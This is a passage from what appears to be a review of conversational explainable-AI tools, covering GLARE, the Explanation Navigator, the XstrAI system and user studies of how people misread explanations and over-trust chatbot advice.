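*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) applies the same idea to global explanations that are too long to read. Its example is a model that classifies photographs by scene. For each photograph, a local method finds small sets of objects that are enough for the model to recognise the scene, such as a bed and a wall for a bedroom. Combining these sets gives a global explanation, which can contain thousands of rules.

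GLARE stores the explanations in a database. A language model turns the user's question into a database query, using 24 templates for tasks such as counting objects or comparing two kinds of scene. Another language model puts the result into words, and the screen also shows photographs as examples.

One sample question is which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms. The reply is that walls do 80 percent of the time and sofas 60 percent, with no mention that these figures come from only 15 images. The reply also sounds like a fact about living rooms, but the database records which objects mattered to the model's prediction, and a photograph could contain a sofa that didn't.

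GLARE returned the right result for 95.2 percent of new questions of the types it was trained on, compared with 74.4 percent for a program that matches fixed text patterns. It scored 89.6 percent on a second dataset with different objects and scenes. But it was right on only 35 percent of 300 less familiar questions. It handled 45.1 percent of familiar requests in unusual wording and 19.5 percent of requests that needed a new type of query.

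Even so, 99.3 percent of the queries for these unfamiliar questions ran without an error. When GLARE has no suitable template, it tends to use the closest one it has, which Vasu and Mangannavar call "graceful degradation". This is arguably worse for the user than a failure. Someone who asks how many bedrooms have a lamp or a mirror but not both might get the number that have either, with nothing to suggest a mistake. A tool could reduce this risk by showing, above each reply, the question it actually answered. The evaluation included no users, so it is unclear how often people would notice such errors.

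TalkToModel had similar problems with unfamiliar requests. Its best version produced exactly the right command for 64 to 77 percent of reworded questions, depending on the dataset, but for only 24 to 51 percent of questions that combined operations in a new way. Both systems used small language models that are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Even with a better model, "the most important factor" could mean the most important for this applicant or for everyone, unless the conversation makes it clear.

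### Which explanations go together

A conversational tool also has to choose what to show next. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each corrects likely misreadings of the other. An added explanation should provide new information, give a broader or more detailed view, and avoid repetition. It should also have enough in common with the original for the reader to connect them.

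They write the information that explanation Y adds to explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with X. The best pair doesn't have the highest possible value, because two explanations with nothing in common are hard to connect. The paper suggests measuring H by, for example, the number of features or the length of the explanation, but it gives no specific way to calculate the overlap. The formula therefore describes the trade-off more than it measures it.

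By these criteria, some combinations of local and global explanations are poor. For example, a reader may see no connection between one person's counterfactual and a ranking of feature importance for everyone. A counterfactual also pairs poorly with a set of decision rules, because the two largely repeat each other.

A counterfactual is more useful alongside attributions for the same person. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart attack, and cholesterol has the largest attribution. From the attributions alone, the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is the only solution. The counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would also change the prediction. From the counterfactual alone, the patient might think that blood pressure and exercise contributed most to the predicted risk, but the attributions show that cholesterol did.

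The paper didn't test these pairs on users. A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that choosing a good pair isn't enough.

### When the right explanation doesn't help

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning. The participants looked at a fictional applicant called Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit. A model gave Alex a score of 31, and he needed 50. They saw three local explanations, one at a time: Alex's SHAP attributions, a counterfactual and his ICE curves. For each one, they had to say:

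- which three features had affected the score most;
- whether the current value of a certain feature had helped or hurt;
- whether a higher value would raise or lower the score;
- what Alex could change to reach 50.

None of the explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions. Participants generally read the charts correctly, but they rarely noticed when a chart didn't contain the answer. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its ICE curve. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. Four thought that a negative attribution showed which way to change a feature, and one of them reasoned, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

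These inferences are plausible but unreliable. Someone with eight loans may lose points because the model gives higher scores to people with about four, so a ninth loan would lower the score further. A steep ICE curve doesn't prove that a feature is important either. In a linear model with independent features, an applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of zero for income, however steep the curve is.

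Xuan and colleagues adapt a term from software development, "leaky", to describe explanations that simplify how a model works but hide details readers need to know which conclusions the explanations support. Without those details, readers rely on their own assumptions.

The participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Many still relied on their favourite chart. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, and the attributions seemed to match that ranking, which made the mistaken method look valid. Another couldn't make sense of the attributions and ignored them.

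Finally, the participants used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This made the information easier to find but often didn't correct the misreading. One participant read the attributions and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones, even though the earlier paper had recommended combining these two kinds of explanation. Another was confused because a global ranking differed from Alex's, and the chatbot didn't explain that the two rankings described different things.

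The nine interviews show how someone can have the right local and global explanations and still misunderstand both, but they are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

### Explaining what a chart can't show

The Explanation Navigator adds a correction to the usual conversation. It starts with one explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
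2. Check whether the current explanation can answer it.
3. If it can't, explain why.
4. Show an explanation that can, and explain why it is suitable.

If a user looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, the Navigator replies that the curve can't rank the features because it varies only one of them. It then shows the applicant's attributions and keeps the ICE curve on the screen for comparison. This design follows research on correcting misconceptions, which finds that people learn more when a text explains why a belief is wrong and also gives the right answer.

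The developers wrote a reference entry for each method, covering its purpose, how it works and which conclusions it doesn't support, so the language model doesn't have to work out the method's limits by itself. The entry for SHAP also deals with ambiguous questions. If users ask for the most important factor while discussing their own score, the Navigator should give a local answer. Ordinary code then runs the chosen method on the predictive model.

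Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator with 316 people, divided into six groups of 51 to 54. Three groups saw SHAP attributions and three saw ICE curves. For each type of explanation, one group saw only the explanation and a short note about it, another used a chatbot that explained the limits but didn't show a further explanation, and the third used the full Navigator.

The chatbot users asked at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without using the chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four of these questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

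| Questions | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who saw only the explanation did little or no better than chance on the unanswerable questions. Telling people the explanation's limits helped, and showing them a suitable explanation as well helped more. The Navigator also improved scores on the answerable questions, by 13.4 percentage points for ICE curves, so it didn't simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often.

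Some of the benefit may come from the trial's design. The researchers told chatbot users to explore what the explanation could and couldn't show, and suggested questions about that. These participants also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without a chatbot. But both chatbot groups got the same instructions and took about the same time, so these factors don't explain why the full Navigator did better than the chatbot that only explained the limits.

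The test also suited the Navigator because it asked about the same kinds of misreading that the Navigator's reference entries had drawn from the interviews. The Navigator might do less well with mistakes its developers hadn't anticipated. The trial also had no group with a chatbot that gave the right explanation without mentioning its limits, so the evidence that this approach doesn't work still comes from the nine interviews.

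Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The trial also used only two starting explanations, both local, and most participants knew little about AI. Some questions asked whether a feature was the most important for all applicants, which tests whether people mistake a local explanation for a global one, but the paper combines these answers with those to the other unanswerable questions. Because nobody started with a global explanation, the trial doesn't show whether the Navigator would stop someone from applying an average to a single person.

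The Navigator can also choose the wrong method. In a manual check of 100 questions from the trial, it chose a suitable method for 83. Participants asked roughly 12 questions each, so at that rate a typical user would get about two answers based on an unsuitable method.

People rated the full Navigator as more useful than the version that only explained limits. With SHAP, explaining only the limits made people rate the explanation as less detailed, even though the chart was the same. A company may therefore be reluctant to mention limits unless it can also offer the missing information.

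### Fluent replies and misplaced trust

A conversation can also make people trust a model too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Participants made their own decision, then saw a model's advice and could change their mind. The model was right 70 percent of the time.

One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP for the current applicant and partial dependence plots for the whole model. Each of these four groups used a different tool: a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that also asked participants about the features behind their own decisions, or a chatbot based on GPT-4 that accepted any question.

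| Interface | Kept a correct decision when the advice was wrong | Switched to correct advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot about the user's reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether or not it was right, so accuracy hardly changed. The effect was strongest with the GPT-4 chatbot, where people who were right at first almost always switched after seeing wrong advice. No group did as well as the model alone. Having both local and global explanations didn't protect people from bad advice.

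He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. Because the model was wrong about only three applications, each participant had at most three chances to resist bad advice.

The GPT-4 group also had the lowest score for understanding the model's features. This score compared the three features that people considered most important to their own decision with the SHAP ranking, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would score low. According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but in the paper's tests neither measure differed significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots.

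The Navigator might reduce this problem by making people more aware of what they don't know, but this is untested. Its trial measured how well people understood the explanations, not whether they followed bad advice.

A reply can also seem convincing because it refers back to the conversation. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a traveller who mentions having a child and liking the outdoors. An assistant recommends a destination and says it chose family-friendly parks for those reasons. The traveller can't tell whether these details affected the recommendation or the assistant added them afterwards to justify it. Although the scenario is only an illustration, it shows why a reply should come from an analysis of the model and not only from the conversation.

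### The same numbers for different readers

Accurate replies can also be too technical. In another scenario from Mathur and Desai, a health app tells a 72-year-old woman to discuss a problem with her doctor. When she asks why, it lists her blood pressure, fatigue and medication scores. The figures are correct, but they confuse her, and she never mentions the problem to her doctor.

XstrAI, the system in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, explains the same SHAP values differently to patients, clinicians and data scientists. A fixed record contains the prediction, the SHAP values and the claims the text may make. One language model plans the explanation for a particular reader, another writes it, and a third checks it against the record. If the check finds a problem, the system can revise the text up to twice.

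In one case, a draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender as reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had pushed the model toward a negative one. The checker detected the error and sent the draft back. Calculating the numbers separately doesn't prevent a language model from reversing their meaning. Fixed templates like TalkToModel's avoid this risk but are harder to adapt to the reader.

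In tests on diabetes and stroke predictions, evaluators preferred XstrAI's texts for patients and clinicians to those of all 11 alternatives. For data scientists, simpler single-prompt systems did better. The evaluators were language models and people from each audience. XstrAI covers only local explanations, but a shared record could also help a lender keep its letter to an applicant consistent with its report to an auditor.

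### Knowing what to ask

Truss and colleagues point out that conversational systems rely on users knowing which questions to ask. The user studies in this section don't test very well whether users know this, because the researchers gave TalkToModel's participants their questions, and the GPT-4 chatbot and the Navigator both suggested questions to their users.

The Navigator can correct a misreading only if the user asks something that reveals it. A user who assumes that the steepest ICE curve marks the most important feature, and doesn't ask about it, will never see the correction. Text shown beside a chart by default avoids this problem. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, such text increased perceived understanding most among people with the least experience of explanation tools.

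Asking about a pattern one doesn't suspect is even harder. In the earlier example, the lender's penalty for employment gaps falls more heavily on women. A woman who asks why she was refused and what she could change will get correct answers about her employment gap. She will learn about the disparity only if she thinks to ask how the model treats other people, or if the tool shows it unprompted. The lender decides what the tool shows unprompted and has little reason to include a comparison that could be used against it.
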